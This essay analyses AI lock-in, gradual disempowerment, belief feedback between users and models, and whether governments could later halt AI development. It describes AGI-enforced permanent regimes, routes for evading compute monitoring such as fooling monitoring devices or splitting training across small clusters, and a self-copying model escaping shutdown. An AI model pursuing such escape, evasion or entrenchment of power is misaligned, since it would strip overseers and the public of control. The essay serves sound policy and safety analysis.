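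Jakob Thomä, who runs Theia Finance Labs, says that silicon boundaries, unlike climate thresholds, can move. He says strong regulation and digital literacy push them outwards, so that society can use more AI safely, while weak institutions bring them closer. He describes the climate as having "relatively clear physical thresholds: 1.5 degrees, 2 degrees". This is a common mistake, since governments negotiated those limits and the physical thresholds are far less certain.

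The contrast is also too sharp, because climate thresholds can depend on other conditions too. The Amazon, for example, tolerates less clearing in a hotter and drier climate. Moving boundaries are therefore not in themselves a weakness in the project, but they can become impossible to test. If a country doubles its use of AI and stays stable, someone can always say that its boundary moved outwards, and if it becomes unstable, that the boundary moved closer.

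The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group plans three years of research, including indicators for each boundary and scores from experts. To make a boundary testable, the researchers would have to say in advance how much AI use would cross it and under what conditions. To test a claim of irreversibility, they would also need to follow places that later reduced their AI use, such as a school district that banned AI after several years of use, and measure whether students' skills came back.

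## Lock-in of values and power by advanced AI

Lock-in is a state of society, such as a set of values or a distribution of power, that persists because changing it has become very hard. A school district can give up AI and see whether its students' skills return, because somebody is free to make that decision. Under lock-in, a whole society would lose this kind of freedom.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could make a lock-in of values and power last for millions of years. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They claim that lock-in would then be feasible, but say much less about how likely it is.

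### How a regime could last for millions of years

Suppose a world government wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution as the drafters do, then stores the AGI. After the drafters die, officials could ask it what they would have thought of a new dilemma.

Digital information can be stored almost without error. Suppose each copy of a digit independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of an error falls to about 0.03%, and with five copies to about 0.001%. Keeping copies on several continents would protect the information from any local disaster.

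The government then gives AGIs all the jobs on which its survival depends, from policing to generating electricity. AGIs loyal to the constitution would not join a coup, as human soldiers can, or grow old and hand over to successors who may want something else, as human rulers do.

An AGI has to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter its values. To prevent this, the government could restart the original version to judge difficult cases, frequently return its other AGIs to a tested state, and let many copies vote. If some argument reliably changed the AGIs' minds, the government could keep them from hearing it, or even halt research in philosophy. Loyal AGIs could also outnumber everybody else, which would give the government enough of them to watch anyone who might build a rival army.

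The argument therefore has three premises: developers can align an AGI with a fixed goal, nothing inside the system makes that goal drift, and no outside rival is strong enough to interfere. Finnveden and colleagues think alignment would be easier here than usual, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant government could ban faster competitors, giving it time for slow and expensive safety checks. They are less sure about alignment and drift than about storage and defence, and can't rule out every source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens.

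This confidence seems too high, because redundancy protects only against independent failures. Identical copies share flaws, so an argument that corrupts one may corrupt them all, and resetting them restores any flaw in the original. Finnveden and colleagues accept that errors are not independent in large accidents, and they name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about defence. The premise about rivals is also hard to satisfy, since no government has ever dominated the whole world.

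### Rulers who could change course but won't

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill says he thinks it is a mistake to define lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because a dictator may be able to change society but never want to. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by defining lock-in as a large and lasting fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the future will turn out. By that definition, human extinction is also lock-in.

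MacAskill uses the term persistent path dependence for the broader idea that an early event that could have gone differently affects society for as long as civilisation lasts. AGI-run institutions are one way this could happen. Rulers might also stop their own ageing or copy their minds into computers. They might design the next generation, most of which would probably be AIs, to share their values, and would then have no need to spy on citizens because none would rebel. Even without a dictator, change might slow down if there were no major inventions left to make or if defending territory became much easier than conquering it.

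There is some historical evidence that powerful people would try to lock in their values. MacAskill quotes examples from his book *What We Owe the Future*, including Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But these examples are better evidence that people want to lock in their values than that they can, since the religious uniformity that the crusade defended did not last.

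### Putting a number on "permanent"

If a regime has the same chance p of ending every year, its chance of lasting t years is

(1 − p)^t ≈ e^(−pt)

and its half-life, the time by which it has an even chance of having ended, is about 0.69/p. This is the arithmetic of a decaying gas. With p at 1% the half-life is 69 years, about the same as for CFC-12.

| Yearly chance of ending | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
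|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 690,000 years | 99.9% |

For a regime to have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, p, its chance of ending in any given year, must be about 0.01%, so calling a regime permanent implies that p is very small.

The risk need not stay constant. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that is very likely to survive for 10 years, uses them to secure another 20, uses those to secure another 40, and so on. If the chance of surviving each stage is 90%, the government has a 35% chance of still being in power after ten stages, or about 10,000 years, whereas with a constant p of 1% it would have almost no chance. But its chance of survival keeps falling with every stage. To have a good chance of lasting forever, the government must also reduce the risk per stage.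 If the risk halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that the government never falls is about 81%.

In this scenario, the regime's opponents could pass the point of no return in the first decade, long before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

The yearly chance that the regime ends, p, is roughly the sum of the yearly risks from invasion, rebellion, drift, disasters and everything else, so the largest of these matters most. Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying civilisation this century, or about one in a million a year. If nothing else could end the regime, its half-life would be about 690,000 years.

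Past governments provide evidence about the human risks. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish invasion. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if people did not age. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was the main cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, so ending aging might do more to preserve dictators' ideology than to keep them in office.

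No record of this kind could show that a regime run by AGIs has a yearly probability of failure, p, as low as 0.0001. To be 95% confident of that, researchers would need about 30,000 years of observation without a failure, such as 300 regimes that each survived a century. They can test parts of the argument sooner by measuring whether AIs keep their goals after long periods of learning, whether copies fail together, and how often attackers break into well-defended systems. Running thousands of copies at once would provide a lot of experience quickly, though only of situations the testers had thought to create.

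### Losing influence without a dictator

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. People influence these systems deliberately as voters and consumers, but they also have influence as workers, taxpayers and soldiers because these systems can't function without them. If AI does the work instead, this second kind of influence shrinks. The route to lock-in they describe requires neither a world government nor an AI that seeks power.

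Several feedbacks could speed this up. Companies that keep humans in charge may lose business to those that don't. As people earn less, they spend less, so the economy responds less to what they want. Companies and workers who expect automation invest less in training, which makes automation more attractive. Companies can use the profits from AI to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more AI. A state funded by taxes on those profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

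Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent because AI could end governments' dependence on people. In the past, even the worst regimes relied on people, and collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. This dependence removed bad regimes much as natural processes remove a pollutant.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted during gradual disempowerment. If progress stalled while companies still needed many human workers, those workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

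Another objection is that people could live well without wages, from shares in AI companies or payments from the state. Kulveit and colleagues accept this possibility and call it relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. Whether people can reverse this depends on whether they can still vote to change it, and they would be in a much better position with wealth and working elections than with neither.

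It is also uncertain whether the feedbacks are strong enough. For labour's share of national income to keep falling by itself, each one-point fall would have to cause a further fall of at least one point. According to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, labour's share of the US economy has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so earlier waves of automation did not set off such a decline. They argue that earlier machines replaced people in narrow tasks, whereas AI could replace them in nearly all mental work. This is a good reason not to rely on the historical record, but we can't infer from it how strong the feedback would be.

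### Beliefs that pass between users and models

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a feedback loop that may already exist. Developers train language models on what people write and prefer, and the models then influence what people believe. When a model repeats a user's own opinion, the user may mistake it for independent confirmation.

Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 users, who all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy observations, tells the AI what they believe and hears back a summary of everyone's beliefs. Nobody allows for the fact that the summary already contains their own view. The group settles on a false value if

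(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 are enough. In 15 simulated runs with the left-hand side at 0.9, the group found the truth. At 1.1, every run ended on a false value. Above the threshold, repetition makes confidence grow exponentially, while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. Early errors become too entrenched for later observations to correct.

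The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a "false" belief can be only very slightly wrong. The group's final belief is an average of everyone's observations, in which the early ones count most. With 100 users, equal weights and a left-hand side of 1.1, the group would be far too confident, but the equations imply that its typical error would be only about 2% of the error in one person's observation.

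The error is reversible in this model, which has a threshold but no hysteresis. If users became more sceptical and the left-hand side fell to 0.9, the exaggerated confidence would shrink by about 5% a round, and new evidence would eventually correct the belief.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people discussed four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's views. On one topic, the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, they began in two opposing camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all held the same view. The simulation illustrates how opinions could converge, but it doesn't show how much real people would defer to such an authority, because the researchers told the simulated people how much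 to trust it and the same language model played every part.

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts, though in some cases the range grew over time. A new version may also attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks, which could change the range of concepts without changing anyone's beliefs. To test for lock-in, researchers would have to follow the same people's beliefs and see whether contrary evidence or a break from the model could still change them.

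### Two models that borrow tipping mathematics

Two other papers apply the mathematics of climate tipping to AI more directly. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) treats a catastrophic AI failure as a fold, in which a stable state disappears when a control variable crosses a threshold. The state could be a measure of how misaligned an AI is. Perrier does not specify the control variable, but suggests computing power, the AI's own power or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards. The paper contains no data, and the threshold is an assumption.

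Perrier's main claim is that the chance of an extreme loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. The proof requires x to become infinitely large just past the threshold, but the paper's own example behaves differently. Its formula, V = x³ − αx, describes a landscape in which the system rolls downhill like a ball. The ball can rest where the slope, 3x² − α, is zero and the ground curves upwards, which is at

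x = √(α/3)

The threshold is at α = 0, and x is close to zero just past it. If the loss is x², it equals α/3, so the loss is large only when α is far above the threshold. The formula also has no stable state when α is below zero, where Perrier assumes that the AI is safe. Keeping α below a real threshold would still prevent the loss that Perrier describes, but the chance of crossing it could be much higher than the chance of a catastrophe.

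In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) derives hysteresis in a narrower and more concrete setting. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to override it. A customer who buys AI-assisted legal or medical work can't easily tell whether the provider's staff still have that ability. The provider can vouch for its staff by promising to pay several times the customer's loss if the work fails, but courts may refuse to enforce large penalties. Since 2015, English courts have asked whether a penalty is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest.

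Bauer assumes that courts will accept human oversight as such an interest only when the expected penalty is large enough to distinguish providers with real oversight from those without. Suppose people expect courts to enforce penalties of m times the loss. In the version for England, their expectation then moves towards

1 + 3F(m)

where F(m) is the share of cases in which a multiple of m is large enough. If m starts above about 1.77 it rises to 4, and if it starts below 1.77 it falls to 1, which is plain compensation.

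A temporary shock can therefore have a lasting effect. Suppose insurers stop covering AI errors, so that providers can afford to pay only 1.5 times the value of a contract. After one period, m has fallen from 4 to 2.51 and will recover if the insurance returns. After three periods, m is below 1.77 and will keep falling to 1 even if full insurance returns.

The threshold of 1.77 is calculated from assumed inputs. The upper limit of 4 comes from one English dispute in which courts accepted a default interest rate of four times the standard rate. When Bauer tried other inputs, the threshold ranged from about 1.6 to 2.2. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human oversight as a legitimate interest under this test, and a ruling against it would remove the feedback. Software has checked the logic of the irreversibility proof but can't check its assumptions about how judges behave.

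The change is also irreversible only in a limited sense. Restoring the insurance does not restore the penalties, but an authoritative judgment could restore them at once. Chance changes in contracts could also restore them, after about 300 periods on average if expectations fluctuate a lot, or more than 10³⁴ periods if they fluctuate a quarter as much. Nobody has measured the fluctuations. Bauer says what would count against the theory, whereas Perrier's model is too general for such a test. If the theory is right, English courts should enforce large penalties almost always for some types of contract and almost never for others, with few types in between.

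### Who keeps the new state in place

If Greenland's ice sheet tips, it will keep melting without further human action because its surface will have sunk into warmer air. A locked-in regime, by contrast, would last only as long as its enforcers kept finding rebels, repairing computers and checking one another for drift. They could fail at any of these tasks or change their minds. Crossing a threshold of power is therefore not enough to make a regime permanent, and its yearly chance of failure afterwards matters at least as much.

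Unlike a melting ice sheet, a regime can resist people's efforts to reverse the change. It can learn from failed rebellions and take away the means of the next one. A successful regime would also control the elections, courts and armies that a society would normally use to recover from a bad government. Lock-in may therefore need more upkeep than the loss of an ice sheet, but be harder to reverse on purpose.

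Gradual disempowerment is closer to the collapse of an ice sheet, because competition could keep it going without anyone enforcing it. A company that went back to human workers would lose money, whatever its managers wanted. But laws govern how companies compete, and people could still change those laws for as long as governments needed their votes or their work.

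## The option to halt AI development later

A government that still answers to its voters could pass laws to keep people in charge of AI, but it would also have to enforce them. The most drastic law would stop companies from developing more capable models. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could still carry out such a halt if they decided on it later.

Barnett wants governments to keep the capacity to halt AI development if they come to believe that further development poses unacceptable risks. The paper does not call for a halt today, and a government could value this capacity without expecting to use it.

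### What a halt would require

Barnett starts with a limit on how many operations anyone may use to train a model. To enforce it, governments would move every large cluster of AI chips into data centres they can monitor, where devices on the hardware would check for forbidden training. Governments would also track newly made chips and restrict research on more efficient training, which could let developers build a dangerous model without exceeding the limit. Each country would let the others check its compliance, because few would hold back for long if they suspected a rival of continuing training.

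People could go on using existing models during a halt, which would make it much cheaper. They could do so only because, in Barnett's view, none of today's models is "catastrophically dangerous". He uses the term for any model that could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop another model that could, or be modified to do either. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor the far smaller clusters that can run it, and they could not confirm that its developer had deleted every copy.

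### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett describes fifteen developments that could make halting AI development much harder or even impossible. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Governments lose track of existing chips; new chips come from too many places to track | Developers learn to fool the monitoring |
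| Limits on training | Training keeps getting more efficient; new methods need far less computing, or models gain dangerous abilities by running for longer | Developers can train across many small clusters; restrictions on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one; its weights get out; a model that can run without human help gets out | | |
| Politics | | Society depends on AI or the public supports it; power shifts between countries, or they go to war | AI companies gain influence; countries refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations |

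These ratings are Barnett's own judgements rather than calculations from data, and he does not say how soon a reversal would have to happen. He also seems unsure how reversible the spread of chips is. He rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but writes elsewhere that their wide spread "might be effectively irreversible".

Chips wear out, which is an argument for the milder rating. Suppose governments controlled all new chips and a tenth of the existing untracked chips failed each year. After ten years, about 35% of the untracked chips would be left. But if training became three times as efficient each year, the amount of useful training the remaining chips could do would still grow 2.7-fold annually (0.9 × 3). Controlling the supply of chips would therefore achieve little unless governments also slowed research on training efficiency.

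Ross and Woodward, two philosophers of science, provide a way to distinguish "difficult" from "almost impossible". They call a change irreversible if returning its cause to its original state does not undo it. People can still undo some irreversible changes by other means. For instance, ending chip smuggling would not bring back the chips already smuggled, but the police could seize them. Nobody has a practical way to put a burned letter back together, however. An efficient training method is more like the burned letter, because nobody can make thousands of researchers forget what they have read.

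All three pathways that involve dangerous models are in the "almost impossible" column. A model that could copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help might be the hardest to shut down. None of the political pathways is in that column, perhaps because leaders can change their minds. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for inspections. Under those treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

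The ratings treat each pathway separately, which makes some look safer than they are. Barnett also charts how the pathways affect one another, and in that chart eight of the other fourteen can lead directly to somebody training a catastrophically dangerous model. For example, a company might learn to fool the monitoring devices. This failure is reversible, because inspectors could later discover it and install better devices. But if the company had already trained a dangerous model, the better devices would come too late to prevent it.

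Barnett admits that none of the pathways has a clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could drive dangerous AI development by itself. He concludes that governments should act early because a clear signal might arrive too late. He recommends putting location trackers in new chips and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. He would also keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections and require developers to report what their models can do.

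Not knowing where a threshold lies is a weak reason to act early, since the threshold may be far away. Barnett's conclusion also depends on his claim that these measures would impose relatively little burden today. That is plausible for reporting requirements but less obvious for limits on chip sales, which would leave universities and small companies dependent on a few large providers.

### How strong is the net?

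Readers on the forum LessWrong debated whether a point of no return is a fact about the world. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post about the date of AI takeover, the writer Zack M. Davis objected that the concept makes sense only relative to a class of interventions, and gave the example of a falling ball.

A ball with a mass of 1 kg gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. Ignoring air resistance, its momentum (mass times speed) after t seconds is

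momentum = 9.8t kg·m/s

A net that can stop 49 kg·m/s can catch the ball for the first 5 seconds, and a net twice as strong can catch it for 10. (Davis describes the net's strength as a force, but the force on a falling ball stays the same while its momentum grows.) A ball dropped from 200 metres lands after about 6.4 seconds, so the weaker net has a deadline of 5 seconds, while the stronger one can catch the ball at any point in its fall.

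Davis argues that a buyer can't work out the deadline before choosing a net, because the deadline depends on how strong the net is. The buyer can instead start with the time needed to get a net into place and work out how strong it must be. If that takes six seconds, the net must be able to stop at least 58.8 kg·m/s.

Kokotajlo agreed, and conceded that his post may have made the point of no return seem like an objective fact. But he had defined it relative to a "we", a group whose influence could shrink. Davis objected that influence in the real world was too complicated for anyone to identify a single point at which people lost it. He also argued that a pessimist should believe much of the chance to avoid disaster had already gone, some of it when OpenAI was founded. Kokotajlo answered that he was measuring against the influence people have now, so earlier losses didn't count.

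Barnett's pathways support Davis's point that means matter. If governments monitor only large clusters, developers could evade the limit by spreading a training run across many small ones. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, limiting the memory of those they don't monitor, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. If nobody trusts the monitoring devices, countries could switch their chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Each of these measures would make evasion harder, but would cost more or be more intrusive. Switching off the chips would also end the use of existing models that run on them.

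The pathways also show why Kokotajlo was right to specify an actor. If China refused inspections, the United States could not arrange a verified worldwide halt, but it could still restrict American companies. The refusal would be a point of no return for the worldwide halt but only a setback for the domestic restrictions.

Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations today and that the largest unmonitored cluster can do 10²⁴ in a year. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, that cluster will be able to train the model in a year after ln 1,000 / ln g years. If governments monitored clusters down to a tenth of that size, the deadline would move back to ln 10,000 / ln g years.

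| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years left with the original monitoring | Years left with monitoring of smaller clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Better monitoring adds about two years in one case and half a year in the other. As Davis would expect, the date depends on both the pace of research and what governments are willing to monitor. Even so, the range is narrow enough for the planning Kokotajlo had in mind. A treaty that took ten years to negotiate would come too late in all four cases.

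In the same discussion, another comment pointed out that although people may be able to do less about AI each year, they also learn more about what they need to do. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s.

### When waiting is worth its cost

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop wild land. They showed that if people will know more later, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out the value of keeping the choice open. This option value exists even for someone indifferent to risk.

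Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release an AI model. Releasing it brings a benefit of 12 this year. After that, there is a 60% chance that the model turns out to be useful, with a further benefit of 10, and a 40% chance that it turns out to be harmful, with a loss of 40.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 12 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 | 2 |
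| Wait a year and learn which it is | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | Do not release | 0 |
| Release now, and withdraw the model if it is harmful | 12 + 0.6 × 10 | 18 |

A developer who ignores the chance to learn would compare releasing now, worth 2, with never releasing, worth 0, and would release. But waiting is worth 6 if the developer learns the answer, since the developer then releases the model only if it is useful. If the developer learns nothing during the year, releasing still carries an expected loss of 10, so the developer withholds the model and has given up the 12 without gaining anything. Irreversibility therefore favours waiting only if the developer can learn something by waiting.

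A real test might not settle the question. If it does so with probability s, waiting is worth 6s, which is more than 2 only when s is above one third. Some harms appear only when many people use a model, so a year of private testing could reveal much less than a year of use.

In this example, releasing a model that can be withdrawn is worth more than waiting, because the developer keeps the first year's benefit and still avoids the loss. A hosted model has this advantage if the developer is willing to withdraw it. If the chance of a successful withdrawal is w, release is worth 2 + 16w, which is better than waiting and learning when w is above a quarter.

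A government that wants to keep the option of a halt faces a similar calculation. Suppose tracking chips costs 1, there is a 10% chance of later evidence that a halt is necessary, and a halt would then prevent a loss of 40. If governments would certainly act on the evidence, tracking is worth 4. If there is only a 20% chance that they would act, tracking is worth 0.8, less than it costs. Barnett's technical measures could therefore be a poor investment if governments are too dependent on AI to use them, a situation Alfour calls the soft point of no return.

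### What delay can cost

Delay can do irreversible harm too. In climate economics, Charles Kolstad and Robert Pindyck analysed two irreversibilities that favour opposite policies. Carbon dioxide stays in the air, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a country that replaces its coal plants can't get the money back if warming turns out milder than it feared, which is a reason to wait. Which reason is stronger depends on how bad the damage might be, how much the replacement costs and how soon people will know more.

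In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a much stronger case against delay. He thinks superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human abilities, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, and those who die during a pause can't benefit from any cures that come after it.

Bostrom's analysis counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they will live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If it succeeded, they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives and could expect another 1,400 years. An immediate launch then raises life expectancy if

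(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everybody at once. This is true for any x below about 97%.

Developers could also launch later, after more work on safety. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400) are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

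| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if the risk today is 20% | Best delay if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

When safety improves by only 1% a year, waiting loses more lives than it saves. This is similar to the release example, where waiting without learning was the worst choice. When safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Long delays are best only when safety improves at a rate between these two and the initial risk is high.

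The formula also gives the risk of killing everybody that remains at the best moment to launch, which is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), or about 19% if safety improves by 10% a year. Accepting that risk may maximise the life expectancy of people alive today, but it gives no weight to anyone who would have lived later. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper took future generations into account and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He also says that the new analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, still reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

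In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best policy is usually a short pause late in development. He suggests that developers move quickly until they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then spend some months or a few years testing it before they deploy it fully. Safety research should progress fastest at that stage, because researchers would have the actual system to study. Developers could also launch earlier if the system kept passing tests, or wait longer if it kept failing.

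Barnett would stop before anyone trains such a system, because containing it afterwards would be much harder. Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful later, once the system is finished. Researchers would learn more from that late pause than from an early one if the developer could keep the system secure, but the pause would protect nobody if the weights were stolen in the first week. Governments might therefore lose the option to stop at the stage when researchers could learn the most.

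A late pause may need much of what Barnett proposes anyway. Bostrom writes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause alone for longer than that without losing its lead. A pause of a year or more would require its competitors to stop as well, and they would want proof that everyone had stopped.

Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. If chips and training methods kept improving during the pause, AI could make a sudden and dangerous jump when it ended. Barnett's restrictions on research would reduce this risk, but they might increase another that Bostrom lists, that a temporary pause becomes a permanent ban. A strict worldwide agreement would leave nowhere for development to continue. A permanent ban would be a kind of lock-in, but unlike extinction, it could be reversed by changing the law.

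According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose postponing superintelligence in *AI 2040: Plan A* because they think the disruption could otherwise outweigh the benefits.

### Preparing for harm instead of restricting AI

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect restrictions on who can build AI to become harder to enforce as costs fall, and they think restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a failure at one could do widespread damage. Better defences would help no matter who has the technology. Email filters, for instance, stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

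Barnett's own analysis supports part of this argument. He accepts that limits on computing would probably stop working if training methods kept improving until one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. If efficiency research can't be stopped, a halt only delays dangerous models, and governments need defences for when the delay ends.

Resilience is also limited, because it works best when the first harms are small enough for people to survive and learn from. Societies have improved fire safety and air travel this way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy gradually enough for such learning. Barnett worries about a model that causes a catastrophe before anyone has adapted.

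For now, a government can pursue both resilience and the option to halt, by paying for faster software updates and keeping a register of large chip clusters. Some other measures help one aim at the expense of the other. Discouraging small buyers from owning chips, for example, would make a halt easier, but it would also create the dependence on a few providers that Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid.

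### "Maybe a year"

Nobody knows when governments will lose the option to halt AI, but some people have estimated how long they have. According to Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton attended a closed meeting at the US Capitol on 16 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that when asked how long lawmakers had to act, he said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." Hinton said that AI was already designing better AI, and that many researchers now expected superintelligence within a few years.

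Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* describes two proposals that were before the US Congress. One would require developers to keep the ability to slow, pause or shut down systems that pose serious risks. The other, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would ban superintelligence and temporarily stop advanced AI development. The two proposals would have different deadlines. The shutdown requirement can help for as long as dangerous models run on their developers' servers, but the ban on superintelligence has to take effect before anyone creates it.

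It would also be hard to tell whether Hinton was right. If September 2027 passes without a disaster, that won't refute him, because he gave a deadline for action, not a date for the harm. But many people will probably treat it as a failed prediction. Bostrom lists this as one way a campaign for a pause could backfire, since people whose warnings were ignored could lose credibility when no catastrophe followed.

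Climate campaigners have faced the same problem. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy published an essay in *Nature* called "Three years to safeguard our climate". They wrote that if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020, the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable". Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* revisited the essay in 2020, when the three years were up. The warning may have been right about the strictest Paris goal, but cutting emissions after 2020 still prevented warming. The date was therefore at most a deadline for that goal, and people could easily mistake it for a deadline for acting at all.

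After the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, many news outlets announced a similar deadline, saying the world had 12 years left to prevent a catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, by Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, urged the IPCC to challenge the credibility of such deadlines openly. The Swaddle, an online magazine, quotes the objection that deadlines could provoke "cynical, cry-wolf responses". Others feared that they would make people feel hopeless and give up.

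Patrice Kohl led an online experiment with more than 1,000 people, some of whom read a news article with the 12-year message. The University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* reports that the message made readers see climate change as a greater threat and increased their support for making it a government priority. Readers showed no sign of hopelessness, and the message strengthened their belief that they could do something about climate change, individually and together.

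These results are good evidence against the claim that a deadline makes people despair as soon as they read it. They don't test the objection about crying wolf, because Kohl's team measured reactions to a deadline that was still years away. Researchers would have to question people before and after a deadline passed. The experiment also measured opinions, which are easier to change than laws.

People feel more urgency about a deadline when told how much time is left than when given a calendar year, according to research described by King's College London. "Maybe a year" should therefore get more attention than "by September 2027", though the two are equally likely to be true.

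A yearly probability of losing the option to halt would fit Barnett's pathways better than a date. Nobody has measured this probability, but if it were 15%, for illustration, governments would have an 85% chance of still having the option after one year, 44% after five years and 20% after ten. A warning in this form gives lawmakers a reason to act this year without implying that acting next year will be useless, and a year in which governments kept the option would not discredit it.
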